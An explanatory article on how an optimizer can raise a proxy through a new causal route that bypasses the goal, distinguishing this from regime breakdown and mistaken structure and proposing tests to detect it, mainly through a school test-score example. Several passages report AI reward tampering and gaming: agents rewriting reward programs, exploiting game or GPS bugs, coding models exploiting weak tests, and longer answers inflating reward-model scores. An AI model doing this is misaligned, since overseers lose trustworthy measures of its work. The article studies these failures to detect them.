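# When an optimizer opens a new causal route to its proxy: how this differs from other proxy failures and how to detect it

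## Proxies, causes and two familiar ways a proxy fails

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal. Governments, schools, insurers and AI developers rely on proxies because what they want is often hard to observe. A proxy fails when the actions that raise it stop serving the goal. Sometimes the relation between the two held only over a limited range, and sometimes somebody mistook a correlation for a causal link. In a less familiar kind of failure, the causal link is real and continues to hold, but whoever is maximizing the proxy finds or builds another way to raise it that bypasses the goal.

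Suppose a school district wants its pupils to read well. Reading skill is the goal, V. The district can't observe that skill directly, so it sets a 50-question reading test and pays each school a bonus that grows with its average score. The score is the proxy, P. The school is the optimizer because it chooses its actions to raise P. In other cases the optimizer may be a person, a training process that adjusts an AI system, or the AI system itself. The district is counting on schools to teach reading, which makes pupils better readers, who then answer more questions correctly. Teaching is the intended lever because it raises the proxy by raising the goal.

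### Structural equations and interventions

The district's plan rests on a claim about causes, and structural equations are a standard way to write such a claim down. A structural equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes, plus a noise term for everything else. Let T be the weekly hours of reading lessons and H the amount of reading that goes on at home. Two equations then describe the school:

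V = 2T + H + noise

P = V + noise

The numbers are invented, and V is the number of questions of this kind that a pupil has the skill to answer. With T = 10 and H = 10, V and the score are both about 30. Two more hours of lessons raise both to about 34. In each equation, the variables on the right cause the one on the left, not the reverse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on the knob and the gas connection, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. The flame also needs oxygen, which appears in none of the model's equations. The modeler assumes there is enough oxygen, and the equations give correct answers as long as there is. Any model of this sort leaves out some variables because they stay constant.

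An intervention sets a variable from outside. In a causal model, this means replacing that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. A cook who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. This changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the knob.

Observing a value differs from setting it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates with a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so a low reading is good evidence that a storm is coming. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for a value that somebody has set. In his notation, Pr(storm | reading = low) is higher than Pr(storm), but Pr(storm | do(reading = low)) equals Pr(storm).

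Testing causes this way can mislead. Suppose an experimenter gives patients an inert drug, and they recover because the act of treatment has a placebo effect. The experimenter changed whether they took the drug, and recovery followed, but the drug itself did nothing. The philosophers Woodward and Hitchcock therefore require, as the same entry explains, that an intervention on X must not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. Without that requirement, nobody could attribute the change in Y to X.

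### Why a reliable lever has to be invariant

A causal relation is invariant if it keeps holding when somebody sets its cause from outside. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, used the term for generalizations that stay stable under certain kinds of change. The relation between barometer readings and storms fails this test because it breaks when somebody moves the needle by hand. If an extra hour of lessons adds two points of skill whether the school chose the hour or the district ordered it, the relation between lessons and skill passes. Econometricians call the corresponding property of a whole system autonomy. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) defines a system as autonomous if all its other equations stay the same when an intervention replaces one.

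This matters in practice because the available data predate the intervention. A district considering two more hours of lessons has records only from schools that set their own hours. Perhaps the schools with long hours were in prosperous areas where children also read at home, and some of their extra points were due to H. The district can use these records to predict the effect of adding hours only if it can isolate a relation between T and V that will stay the same once it sets T itself. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states the general principle that, because mechanisms stay fixed, one can study causal relations separately and predict the results of hypothetical manipulations. Correlations alone are not enough, because two systems of equations can fit the same observations exactly and still imply different results for an intervention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy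 shows with a three-variable example.

The statistician Peter Bühlmann gave the idea a sharper form. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, considers data from many environments, which could be countries or stretches of time. Let Y be an outcome and X its direct causes. The distribution of Y given X is the same in every environment that meets two conditions: the environment does not act directly on Y, and it does not change the mechanism by which X produces Y. X itself may shift by any amount. Bühlmann then asks which linear formula for predicting Y has the smallest expected squared error in the worst environment the two conditions allow, that is, which coefficients b minimize

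max over environments e of E[(Yₑ − Xₑb)²]

The answer is the causal coefficients. A formula that also uses correlates that aren't causes may predict better on familiar data, but it can fail in environments where those correlations no longer hold. This is a good reason to rely on causes rather than correlates when intervening on a system without knowing what the intervention will disturb.

*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) stresses, however, that invariance always holds relative to a certain set of changes, so a model may survive some changes and break under others. The grill equations hold under any turn of the knob but would fail without oxygen. Statistical tests for invariance have the same limit because they can cover only the environments in the data, and Bühlmann states that there are typically far more unobserved environments.

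### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Most people now encounter Goodhart's law in a later wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

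Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, argues that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected, rather than spurious ones, which also exist. Test scores fit this description because they may have followed reading skill closely for years when no money depended on them.

Goodhart's law in its short form doesn't specify a mechanism, and several different ones fit it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse, and sorts these effects by what causes the collapse.

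The simplest of these is measurement noise. The pupils with the highest scores are partly the best readers and partly the luckiest guessers. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting harder on the proxy still raises the goal. In their example with a heavy-tailed error (one prone to enormous values), selecting harder drives the expected goal down towards its minimum.

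### Regime breakdown

In regime breakdown, the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. The district's reading test, for example, has 50 questions, so a pupil who can answer exactly 50 such questions gets the same score as one who could answer 70. Scores rise with skill only up to that maximum. Once all its pupils score 50, a school can't raise its scores by teaching them to read better, and the district can't use the test to tell which of two such schools has the stronger readers.

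Manheim and Garrabrant call it extremal failure. On their definition, worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ greatly from the ordinary worlds in which people observed its relation to the goal. They divide it in two. In the first variety the analyst fitted too simple a model, for example a straight line to a curve that looked straight over the observed range. In the second, which they call a change in regime, even a correct model of the observed range is no help, because a different relation applies beyond some threshold a:

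G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

Here G is their goal, M their metric, and x and y are different discrepancies. One of their examples is a wind gauge. Its readings are systematically too low when the wind exceeds the speeds it can tolerate, so a reading near the maximum goes with more damage than the pattern at lower speeds would suggest. The test with a ceiling behaves similarly.

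At other extremes the goal itself suffers, which is worse than losing information. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post in which Garrabrant first proposed the categories, gives an example from basketball. Height helps players, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

The same post has an abstract model of how harder search leads to such places. Proxy and goal are the two coordinates of a point. They are positively correlated, and only points inside a large circle around the origin are possible. If you draw a modest number of points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy value, its goal value will tend to be high too. As the number of draws grows, both values improve for a while. With enough draws, however, the boundary determines the result and the correlation no longer matters, so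 the chosen point ends up beside the circle's outermost point in the proxy's direction, where the goal is back near zero.

### Mistaken structure

Suppose next that the district finds testing too expensive and instead pays schools for the number of books in pupils' homes. Children with many books at home do tend to read well, but suppose this is entirely because parents who love reading both buy books and read to their children. The schools respond to the bonus by handing out books. The count goes up, but reading skill does not change because the parents have not changed. In this failure, called mistaken structure, the proxy and the goal were correlated but lacked the causal link that somebody assumed.

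Manheim and Garrabrant describe the underlying error as an ignored shared cause. The regulator, their word for whoever uses the metric, believes that goal and metric are linked directly or in a causal chain, when in fact a third variable X produces both. In their model the two are normally distributed around X, each with its own independent error. Across homes with different X they rise and fall together; among homes with the same X they are uncorrelated. Acting on such a metric then achieves nothing for the goal, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* makes this the core of what it calls causal failure, with the example of someone who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. (A similarly named entry in the 2018 paper, "shared cause intervention", is a separate thing. There the regulator acts on X itself, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills and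 thereby weakens the correlation between two tests.)

The evidence on real books is more complicated than the supposition. Part of the correlation does seem to come from other factors. *Association between availability of children’s book and the literacy-numeracy skills of children* used surveys from 35 low- and middle-income countries and found that children aged three and four with at least one children's book at home were 2.97 times as likely to be on track in early literacy and numeracy. Adjusting for confounders such as the mother's education and household wealth reduced the ratio to 1.89, and the paper says some confounding probably remains. Children's achievement also affects the number of books at home. Engzell (2021), in *What Do Books in the Home Proxy For?*, compared students' reports with their parents' and concluded that low achievers accumulate fewer books and also underestimate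 how many there are.

Two recent experiments disagree on whether free books help. In a five-year trial by the education researcher Geoffrey Borman, a randomly chosen half of 60 high-poverty schools in Milwaukee received eight books per pupil for the summer. Pupils at those schools gained about two-thirds of a school year, according to ASU News' *Book reading over summer months proven to boost educational gains in kids* (2026). *Does Increased Access to Free Books Improve Reading Achievement?* reports on another 60 schools, in Miami-Dade County, where third-graders in the treated half received three books during the school year. The effects on three later state reading tests were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.002 standard deviations, none statistically significant. The larger number of books in Milwaukee, or their summer timing, may explain the difference, but neither trial isolates those factors. Books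 at home are therefore a fair example of a correlation that overstates a causal effect, but treating them as having no effect at all requires an assumption.

### When the range is ordinary and the cause is real

Suppose the school in the reading test example averages 30 out of 50. To earn the bonus, it starts drilling pupils on the test's item formats, such as picking the best of four titles for a short passage, or a staff member stays behind to alter answer sheets. The average climbs to 38 while reading skill stays at 30. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such conduct as "metric manipulation" and, where an incentive provokes it, the "cobra effect".

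A value of 38 is well within the range where scores had always followed skill, so this is not a regime breakdown. The district also had the causal structure right, because skill does cause scores and two more hours of proper teaching would still add four points. The average moved because of changes in background conditions that the equation P = V + noise left out, since they had never varied much. In earlier years, pupils everywhere were about equally familiar with the item formats, and nobody had a reason to tamper with the answer sheets. Bühlmann's guarantee does not apply, because his first condition excludes interventions that act directly on the outcome, as drill and tampering do.

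## How a new route raises the proxy and leaves the goal behind

A fuller version of P = V + noise gives the missing background condition a variable of its own:

P = f(V) + h(B) + noise

Here f(V) is the number of points that skill V contributes to the score, and h(B) is the number that the bypass variable B contributes. In the reading test, B might be the amount of practice pupils have had with the item formats. While the district was checking the test against other evidence of reading skill, B had the same value B₀ in every school. Since h(B₀) was therefore constant, any difference in scores beyond noise came from f(V). More data of the same kind would not have helped the district estimate the effect of B, because B would still not have varied.

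The bonus then gives schools a reason to change B. A school that does so opens a new route, which is a causal path from its actions to the score that bypasses skill and was inactive or absent when the district chose the test. The function f doesn't change, but the district can no longer work backwards from P to V, since a high score may come from skill, drill or both. If the district keeps using the old conversion, it will attribute all h(B) − h(B₀) extra points to skill.

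### Twenty extra hours

Suppose a school uses a test scored out of 100, and its pupils' average skill and average score are both 50. It has 20 extra hours to use. An hour of teaching adds one point to skill and therefore one to the score. An hour of drill adds two points to the score and none to skill, but the staff first need six hours to collect old papers and work out which question formats recur. In the model's terms, f(V) = V, B is the number of hours of drill, excluding preparation, and h(B) = 2B.

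| Use of the 20 hours | Skill | Score | Points gained through skill | Points that bypass skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teaching | 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| All drill | 50 | 78 | 0 | 28 |
| Half and half | 60 | 68 | 10 | 8 |

A district that ranked schools by score would put the drilled school first, although its pupils read no better than before. If three schools each took one of these options, the correlation between skill and score across them would be about −0.76, with f unchanged.

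The even split gives the lowest score of the three, because the school has to do all the preparation for only four hours of drill. A school that cared only about the bonus wouldn't choose it. But real schools rarely do only one thing, so the mixed row is the one that needs a method of accounting.

The damage also depends on how B differs between schools. If every school drilled equally, all the scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would not change. Similarly, Koretz (2015) writes in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that uniform score inflation would not bias comparisons between teachers. His research indicates, however, that inflation varies with the characteristics of students and schools.

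### Splitting a gain in two

When the two terms simply add, a change in the proxy divides neatly:

P₁ − P₀ = [f(V₁) − f(V₀)] + [h(B₁) − h(B₀)] + change in noise

For the half-and-half school, the gain is (60 − 50) + (8 − 0) = 18 points, 8 of which bypass the goal.

Statisticians study this kind of problem with mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses hiring as an example. An applicant's sex may affect a hiring decision directly or through qualifications, but a discrimination case concerns only the direct effect. In the school's case, the cause is how the school spends its hours, the mediator is skill and the outcome is the score. The part of the gain that goes through skill is the indirect effect, and the part that bypasses skill is the direct effect. These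 names are slightly confusing here because the indirect effect is the one the district intended.

Pearl defines both effects by comparing hypothetical situations. Write a* for no extra hours, a for the even split, V(a) for the skill that results from a, and P(a, v) for the expected score under a if skill were v. The natural direct effect changes the action but keeps skill where it would have been anyway:

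P(a, V(a*)) − P(a*, V(a*)) = 58 − 50 = 8

The natural indirect effect leaves the action alone and gives pupils the skill they would have gained under a:

P(a*, V(a)) − P(a*, V(a*)) = 60 − 50 = 10

Nobody can observe these mixed situations in a single school, because they require the drill without the learning that accompanied it, or the learning without the drill. Pearl gives conditions under which we can still estimate the averages from data on many cases.

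The two effects add up to 18 only because the model is additive. Pearl proves that the total is always the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, which reduces to an ordinary sum in linear models but not in general. Suppose drill helps strong readers more, so that each hour of it is worth 4 percent of a pupil's skill:

P = V + 0.04 × V × B

At a skill of 50, an hour of drill is still worth two points, so the natural direct and indirect effects are still 8 and 10. But the half-and-half school now scores 69.6, a gain of 19.6. The extra 1.6 points exist only because the school both taught and drilled. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes two conventions for such a term. One adds it to the indirect effect, and the other adds it to the direct effect. The bypass therefore accounts for 8 or 9.6 points, depending on the convention.

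Interaction can cause much worse problems than this. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two attack a disease together, but neither works alone. The direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the treatment works. A district in a similar position couldn't sensibly ask what share of a gain was real, but it could still ask how much skill had changed. In the school example, the change is 10 points under either convention.

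Pearl extends the definition to any chosen set of paths by computing the total effect in a modified model where the other paths stay at their baseline values. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies this to training AI agents. The agent receives credit only for what its action achieves along permitted paths, compared with a default action, so it has no incentive to work through the part of the environment its designers want left alone. The designers need a causal model that contains the forbidden path, and the model won't include a bypass variable that nobody has thought of.

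### Where a route can enter

A measurement usually has several stages. An instrument or a judge examines a sample and produces a value, which goes into a record. An optimizer may find a new route to the proxy at any of these stages.

The most obvious place for a new route is the record, as when school staff alter answer sheets. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study similar tampering by AI agents that learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The program that computes the reward typically runs on a nearby computer, and an agent might gain access to its output. Their example is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

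The instrument turns a performance into a number. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which replaces its reward program with one that always returns the maximum reward. An optimizer can also exploit faults in an instrument without changing it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trains AI coding models of four sizes on the fraction of tests they pass in an incomplete test program, deliberately given three exploitable weaknesses, and separately measures whether their code is correct. The models see only the statement of the programming problem, with no description of the weaknesses.

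An optimizer can also leave the instrument alone and change the sample being measured. In another hypothetical case from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. A possible real case comes from Delhi, where critics accused the city's government in 2025 of spraying water around air-quality monitoring stations to lower the readings (The Star, *India's capital accused of tampering with air quality readings*, 2025). They also alleged that it had switched stations off when pollution was heavy, such as during the Diwali fireworks, which would interfere with the record rather than the sample. Officials denied that the data could be manipulated (Pandit, *India*, DW, 2025).

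The Tribune's *concerns raised over micro management of air quality data* reports a different defense from Delhi's environment minister. The minister argued that sprinkling suppresses dust and that the city was doing it everywhere, "including around stations." If so, at least some of the fall in the readings reflects cleaner air for residents. Sprinkling concentrated at the stations would lower the readings but leave most of the city's air unchanged. Sprinkling can therefore lower the readings by the intended route or a new one, depending on where the city does it, and video of a sprinkler beside a monitor can't show which happened.

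Finally, the new route can run through the judge, who may be a person or a model trained to imitate people's judgments. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to generate more "likes." If the intended task is to show people useful content, the algorithm is then changing the judges instead of improving the content. Developers of AI systems often use a reward model, which learns to predict how people would rate a response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws a causal graph in which the features that matter affect the predicted reward through a desired path, and features such as length or style affect it through a second path. An AI system can use the second path to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Length was presumably never constant, but it is still a bypass variable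 because nobody had accounted for its separate effect.

Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" only for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. They exclude gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly specified reward without changing how it is measured or computed. Drilling students on item formats is gaming, because the school doesn't alter the test or the answer sheets. The bypass equation covers both, but locking up the answer sheets would prevent only tampering.

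### When drill also teaches

Teaching to the test is harder to classify than tampering with it, because some of the teaching may make pupils better readers. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) offers a way to separate meaningful gains from inflated ones. It treats a test as a collection of elements, such as topics, skills or features of format. Each element has a test weight, which is how strongly it affects the score, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. The two weights can differ greatly because a test can cover only a small part of a subject.

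One way to exploit the difference is to shift effort towards material the test emphasizes, which Koretz calls reallocation. Suppose reading skill consists of five equally important topics, the test covers two of them, and pupils' skill is 50 in each. The school moves lessons from the three untested topics to the two tested ones. Pupils rise to 65 in the tested topics and fall to 40 in the others, so the score goes up to 65 while average skill over all five topics remains 50. The test measures its two topics correctly, but it is a mistake to treat them as representative of the other three. The bypass variable is the share of lesson time that goes to tested topics. Koretz notes that reallocation can also be an improvement if it moves effort to parts of the subject that matter more.

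Coaching, by contrast, concentrates on narrow and often incidental features of the test, and it can distort the result even for a topic the test covers. Koretz's example is a test-preparation book that had students memorize common Pythagorean triples such as 3:4:5. A student who remembers that a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 has a long side of 5 can answer the question without knowing how to use the Pythagorean theorem. Koretz expects coaching generally to inflate scores or waste time, with one rare exception. If a format is so unusual that pupils do worse than their skill warrants, then B₀ is itself a poor starting point, and some practice with the format makes the score more accurate.

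Most drill presumably lies somewhere between empty tricks and good teaching. If half a point of every two gained at the school that spent all 20 hours on drill came from real learning, its 14 hours of actual drill would raise skill to 57, and the score would still be 78. The district couldn't tell this school from one where drill taught nothing. Drill would also still be a worse use of the time than teaching, because 20 hours of teaching would have raised the pupils' skill to 70.

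### Proxies that cause the goal

So far the proxy has been an effect of the goal, since skill produces scores. A route around skill must then mislead, because it adds points that a reader of the scores will attribute to skill. But a proxy can also be a cause of the goal. In the district's first equation, V = 2T + H + noise, H is the number of hours a week that pupils read at home, which improves their skill. Suppose the district now rewards schools for H. One school lends out books, another gives prizes and a third starts a family reading evening. As long as pupils really read for longer, it doesn't matter which method a school used or whether the district foresaw it.

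There are two exceptions. First, the district will probably have to rely on a log that parents fill in, and parents can write down hours that nobody read. The log is an effect of the hours, so the bypass equation applies again, with H in place of the goal. Second, a school might make room for home reading by cutting lessons. Replacing two hours of lessons with two hours of reading changes V by 2 − 4, a loss of two points. In this case the proxy really rises and the extra reading helps, but cutting the lessons does more harm than the reading does good.

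Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the same distinction with a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If skilled programmers simply tend to contribute more, applicants who add contributions to get past the screen will be no better at the job. If contributing builds skill, they will. Miller and colleagues measure the effect of a decision rule by what happens to the quality Y that the company cares about:

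improvement = E[Y after people respond to the rule] − E[Y]

They classify the incentive as improvement if this is positive and as gaming otherwise. By that definition the half-and-half school improved, because skill rose by 10, even though 8 points of its gain bypassed skill. The definition covers whether an incentive did any good, but not how far to trust the score afterwards.

Miller and colleagues also show that rewarding an effect need not lead to gaming. In their example, X causes Y and Y causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z. A person can change X by Δx and Z by Δz, at a cost of

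½(C₁₁Δx² + 2C₁₂ΔxΔz + C₂₂Δz²)

where the C's are fixed numbers with C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The person's best response is Δx = −C₁₂ and Δz = C₁₁, and since Y moves one for one with X, the improvement is −C₁₂. A negative C₁₂ means that changing the two together is cheaper than their separate costs would suggest. If C₁₁ = 1, C₁₂ = −1 and C₂₂ = 2, X and Z each rise by one, and the whole rise in Z matches the rise in Y. If C₁₂ = 0, the person alters Z alone. If C₁₂ is positive, the person lowers X, and Y falls with it.

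A reading test can work as an incentive for the same reason, provided schools find teaching the easiest way to raise scores. Whether they do depends on the effort and money each method takes, which a causal graph of skill and scores doesn't show. The graph is still necessary. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that bring improvement is at least as hard as causal discovery, because any general procedure for designing them could also be used to discover causal structure.

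### The bypass variable in earlier models

Manheim and Garrabrant's categories already contain most of this structure. They define metric manipulation as an intervention on P itself that replaces its whole equation with a chosen number, which goes further than the bypass equation. A staff member who adds eight marks to every answer sheet changes h(B) but not f, so better readers still score higher. One who gives every pupil 78 removes skill from the equation, so the scores carry no information about it.

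Their cobra effect is closer to the usual case. The name comes from a story, perhaps untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to whatever the agent already wanted. The agent then finds and changes a cause of the metric, B, that was "unobserved or constant" in the structure the regulator had considered. They also describe an "ignored additional cause," where the causal graph is the same but nobody is manipulating the extra variable. If that variable varies in the way the regulator expected errors to vary, it only makes the metric noisier. It can still become a new route later, once somebody has a reason to change it.

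Fronsdal (2024), in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, uses the word "tampering" more broadly than Everitt and colleagues do. It covers any case in which an agent affects the environment's causal dynamics in a way that changes the relationship between proxy and goal, and it doesn't require extreme values. Fronsdal calls the proxy U and the goal U*, and defines a quantity OE that runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a push in some direction lines up with the direction that increases a given variable. A potential tampering mechanism exists if the agent can influence some variable v for which

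OEᵥ(U) × OEᵥ(U*) ≤ 0

Pure drill meets the condition because it raises the score without changing skill, so the product is zero. Teaching raises both, so it doesn't meet the condition. Fronsdal's simplest case, an "independent cause" that affects the proxy but not the goal, is the same as the bypass variable. He also requires that the proxy not cause the goal. When something other than the agent moves the variable, he calls the mechanism "generalization" instead. For example, a publisher that began selling workbooks in the test's format could inflate scores even if no school had tried to.

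As a way to identify new routes, however, the condition is both too broad and too narrow. It includes the color of the classroom walls, which presumably affects neither skill nor scores, so the product is again zero. It also includes a poetry course that improves reading in ways the test doesn't cover, although the course gains the school no points. But it excludes drill that teaches a little, because such drill raises both skill and scores and so has a positive product, even if three-quarters of the points it adds don't come from greater skill. Detecting that case requires comparing how much a variable moves the proxy with how much it moves the goal.

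## How a new route differs from regime breakdown and from mistaken structure

A district that finds test scores no longer track reading skill can't tell why from that alone. The test may have a ceiling, the district may have rewarded something that never affected reading, or schools may have found a way to raise scores without teaching. Three checks can distinguish these cases. All require a direct measure of skill, so suppose the district gives a sample of pupils a long individual reading assessment and attaches no money to the results.

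### Three tests

In the natural-extremes test, the district looks at schools whose proxy was already high before anybody had a reason to raise it. Their goal should be about as high as the usual relation predicts. In the lever trial, the district makes a small change to the supposed lever in randomly chosen schools and checks whether proxy and goal rise together. In the closed-route test, the district keeps the reward and lets schools push the proxy as hard as they can, but blocks the suspected route. It then checks whether the actual goal still differs from what the proxy predicts.

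The equation P = f(V) + h(B) + noise predicts the test results for a new route. At natural extremes, the bypass variable B still has its usual value B₀, so a high score comes from high skill. In the lever trial, the district changes only the teaching, so the score moves only because skill moves. The proxy passes both tests. In the closed-route test, the district holds B at B₀, so the score can rise only through f(V), and the gap closes.

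In a regime breakdown, f itself behaves differently at high values. The proxy passes the lever trial because the trial stays within the ordinary range. The proxy fails at extreme values whether schools reached them naturally or under pressure, and blocking B makes no difference.

In mistaken structure, a shared cause X raises both the proxy and the goal, so the proxy passes the test at natural extremes. The proxy stops tracking the goal when someone changes the proxy without changing X, which happens in both of the other tests.

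The school example illustrates this with invented numbers that leave out noise. The first case is the ceiling on the 50-question test, where scores cannot exceed 50. Before any bonus, pupils at four schools in prosperous areas all score 50, but the individual assessment puts average skill at these schools at 50, 54, 60 and 68. The usual relation predicts a skill of 50 for all four. In an ordinary school, a trial of two more hours of lessons raises both skill and score from 30 to 34. The district then pays the bonus and blocks drill. A school whose skill and score were both 50 adds five hours of lessons, and its skill rises to 60 while its score stays at 50. In this case, the score understates skill by 10 points.

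The next example is the bonus for books at home, which again do nothing by themselves. Before the bonus, children in homes with 20 books have a skill of 26, and those in homes with 100 books have a skill of 38. The district gives 40 books to each of a random set of homes, and the children in those homes read no better. In case parents are exaggerating their counts, the district also sends somebody to count the books. Schools respond by handing out real books. The average home goes from 60 books to 100, and skill should rise to 38 based on the earlier pattern, but it stays at 32.

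In the drill case, the schools that averaged 38 before the bonus also had a skill of 38, and the trial of extra lessons again raises both skill and score by four points. Under the bonus, a school raises its score from 30 to 38 by drilling, with no gain in skill. The district then changes the item formats every year without notice. Drilling no longer raises the score, so the school adds three hours of lessons instead, and skill and score both reach 36.

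| Failure | Natural extremes | Lever trial | Hard optimization with the route shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime breakdown (ceiling) | Fails: score 50, skill anywhere from 50 to 68 | Passes: both rise by 4 | Gap remains: score 50, skill 60 |
| Mistaken structure (books) | Passes: more books, better readers | Fails: 40 more books, no more skill | Gap remains: predicted skill 38, actual skill 32 |
| New route (drill) | Passes: score 38, skill 38 | Passes: both rise by 4 | Gap closes: score 36, skill 36 |

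A proxy can predict outcomes well at natural extremes and then fail badly in a trial. The statistician Thomas Fleming gives an example from kidney disease in a National Academies talk, *Presentation by Thomas Fleming*. Hematocrit is the share of the blood that consists of red cells. Among patients on the same dose of a drug that raises it, every 10 points of hematocrit went with a 30 percent lower risk of death. A higher dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points on average, so deaths should have fallen by at least a quarter, but they rose by 30 percent. Fleming attributes the excess to other effects of the drug, probably including blood clots. The trial shows that raising hematocrit this way was harmful, but it can't show whether hematocrit itself affects survival.

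### Why the lever trial gives false comfort

The lever trial is the test a careful district would most likely run, but a proxy with a new route passes it. At the school with 20 extra hours, a trial would have confirmed that teaching raises skill and score equally. But drill raised the score more than teaching did, so a school that cared only about its bonus would not have taught at all.

The trial accurately measured what happens when the district sets the hours of teaching, but under the bonus the school chooses among everything it could do. To predict that choice, the district would need to know how many points each of the other actions adds and how much money and effort each one takes, including actions that nobody has thought of yet.

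A trial of the bonus itself would be more informative. The district could offer it to a random half of schools and measure both skill and scores in all of them. Schools offered the bonus could choose how to respond, and any route they found would show up as a rise in scores without a matching rise in skill. Even this trial would detect only the routes that schools find while it lasts and with the size of bonus it offers.

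### The missing assumption

To read skill from scores under a bonus, the district has to assume that schools' actions affect scores only through skill. In the notation of mediation analysis, a given skill must bring the same expected score whatever the school does:

P(a, v) = P(a*, v) for every skill level v and every action a open to the school

The lever trial supports this equation for one action, extra lessons. The optimizer picks from the whole list.

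Economists call the same assumption the exclusion restriction. They often want to measure the effect of a treatment on an outcome, such as schooling on wages, when hidden factors like family background affect both. One solution is to find an instrument, something that shifts the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The economist David Card used growing up near a college, which makes people more likely to attend one. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that instruments affect outcomes only through their effect on who takes the treatment (Miranda, 2026, *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects*). If college towns also have better-paid jobs, proximity raises wages by a second path and the method overestimates the effect of schooling.

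In the district's case, the school's action is the instrument, skill is the treatment and the score is the outcome. Drill is the second path from the action to the score. People don't choose where to grow up in order to bias an economist's estimate, so that kind of instrument violates the restriction only by accident. But a school working for a bonus looks for the easiest way to raise its score, so it will tend to pick an action that violates the restriction whenever that action is the easiest.

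Econometrics also gives some idea of how hard the assumption is to check. According to Delbianco's *Testing the Exclusion Restriction with a Single Instrument* (2026), variances and covariances can't test it when there is only one instrument. Adding the instrument to the wage equation doesn't help, because hidden causes still distort the estimate for schooling. Delbianco shows that a test becomes possible when the hidden common cause doesn't follow a normal distribution, because other features of the data can then be used. However, this test was uninformative on Card's data. Even where a test exists, *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that passing it doesn't directly imply that the assumption holds.

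Checking is easier when someone suspects a particular path. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), a guide for applied economists, explains that researchers can test directly whether the instrument affects the suspected path if that path is measurable. A district worried that teachers are drilling students for the test could check whether schools with a bonus buy more workbooks in the test's format. This method works only for a bypass variable that someone has already identified and measured.

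Psychologists make the assumption too, often without stating it. They treat the answers to a questionnaire as effects of one underlying trait, and when a treatment raises the total score they conclude that it changed the trait. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, show that a trial on the total can't support this conclusion, because the treatment may have acted on the answers directly. The individual items can provide evidence against it. Let Xᵢ be the answer to item i, λᵢ how strongly that item depends on the trait, and T whether somebody received the treatment. If the treatment works only through the trait, then for any two items

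[E(Xᵢ | T = 1) − E(Xᵢ | T = 0)] / λᵢ = [E(Xⱼ | T = 1) − E(Xⱼ | T = 0)] / λⱼ

Suppose λ is 0.8 for questions that ask pupils to pick a title and 0.4 for questions that ask them to explain a passage. Lessons that improve reading skill by half a standard deviation raise scores on the two kinds of question by 0.4 and 0.2, and dividing each gain by its λ gives 0.5 both times. Drill on titles might raise the scores by 0.4 and 0. Dividing by λ then gives 0.5 and 0, so the district can reject the idea that drill worked only through reading skill.

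VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the idea to a questionnaire on satisfaction with life. They compared its items with later deaths and found strong evidence against a single underlying trait being responsible for all the causal effects. They also stress that rejecting this structure doesn't show which one is right. For instance, reading may consist of several skills, and good lessons may improve some more than others. The test would also fail to detect a route that happened to raise every item in proportion to that item's λ.

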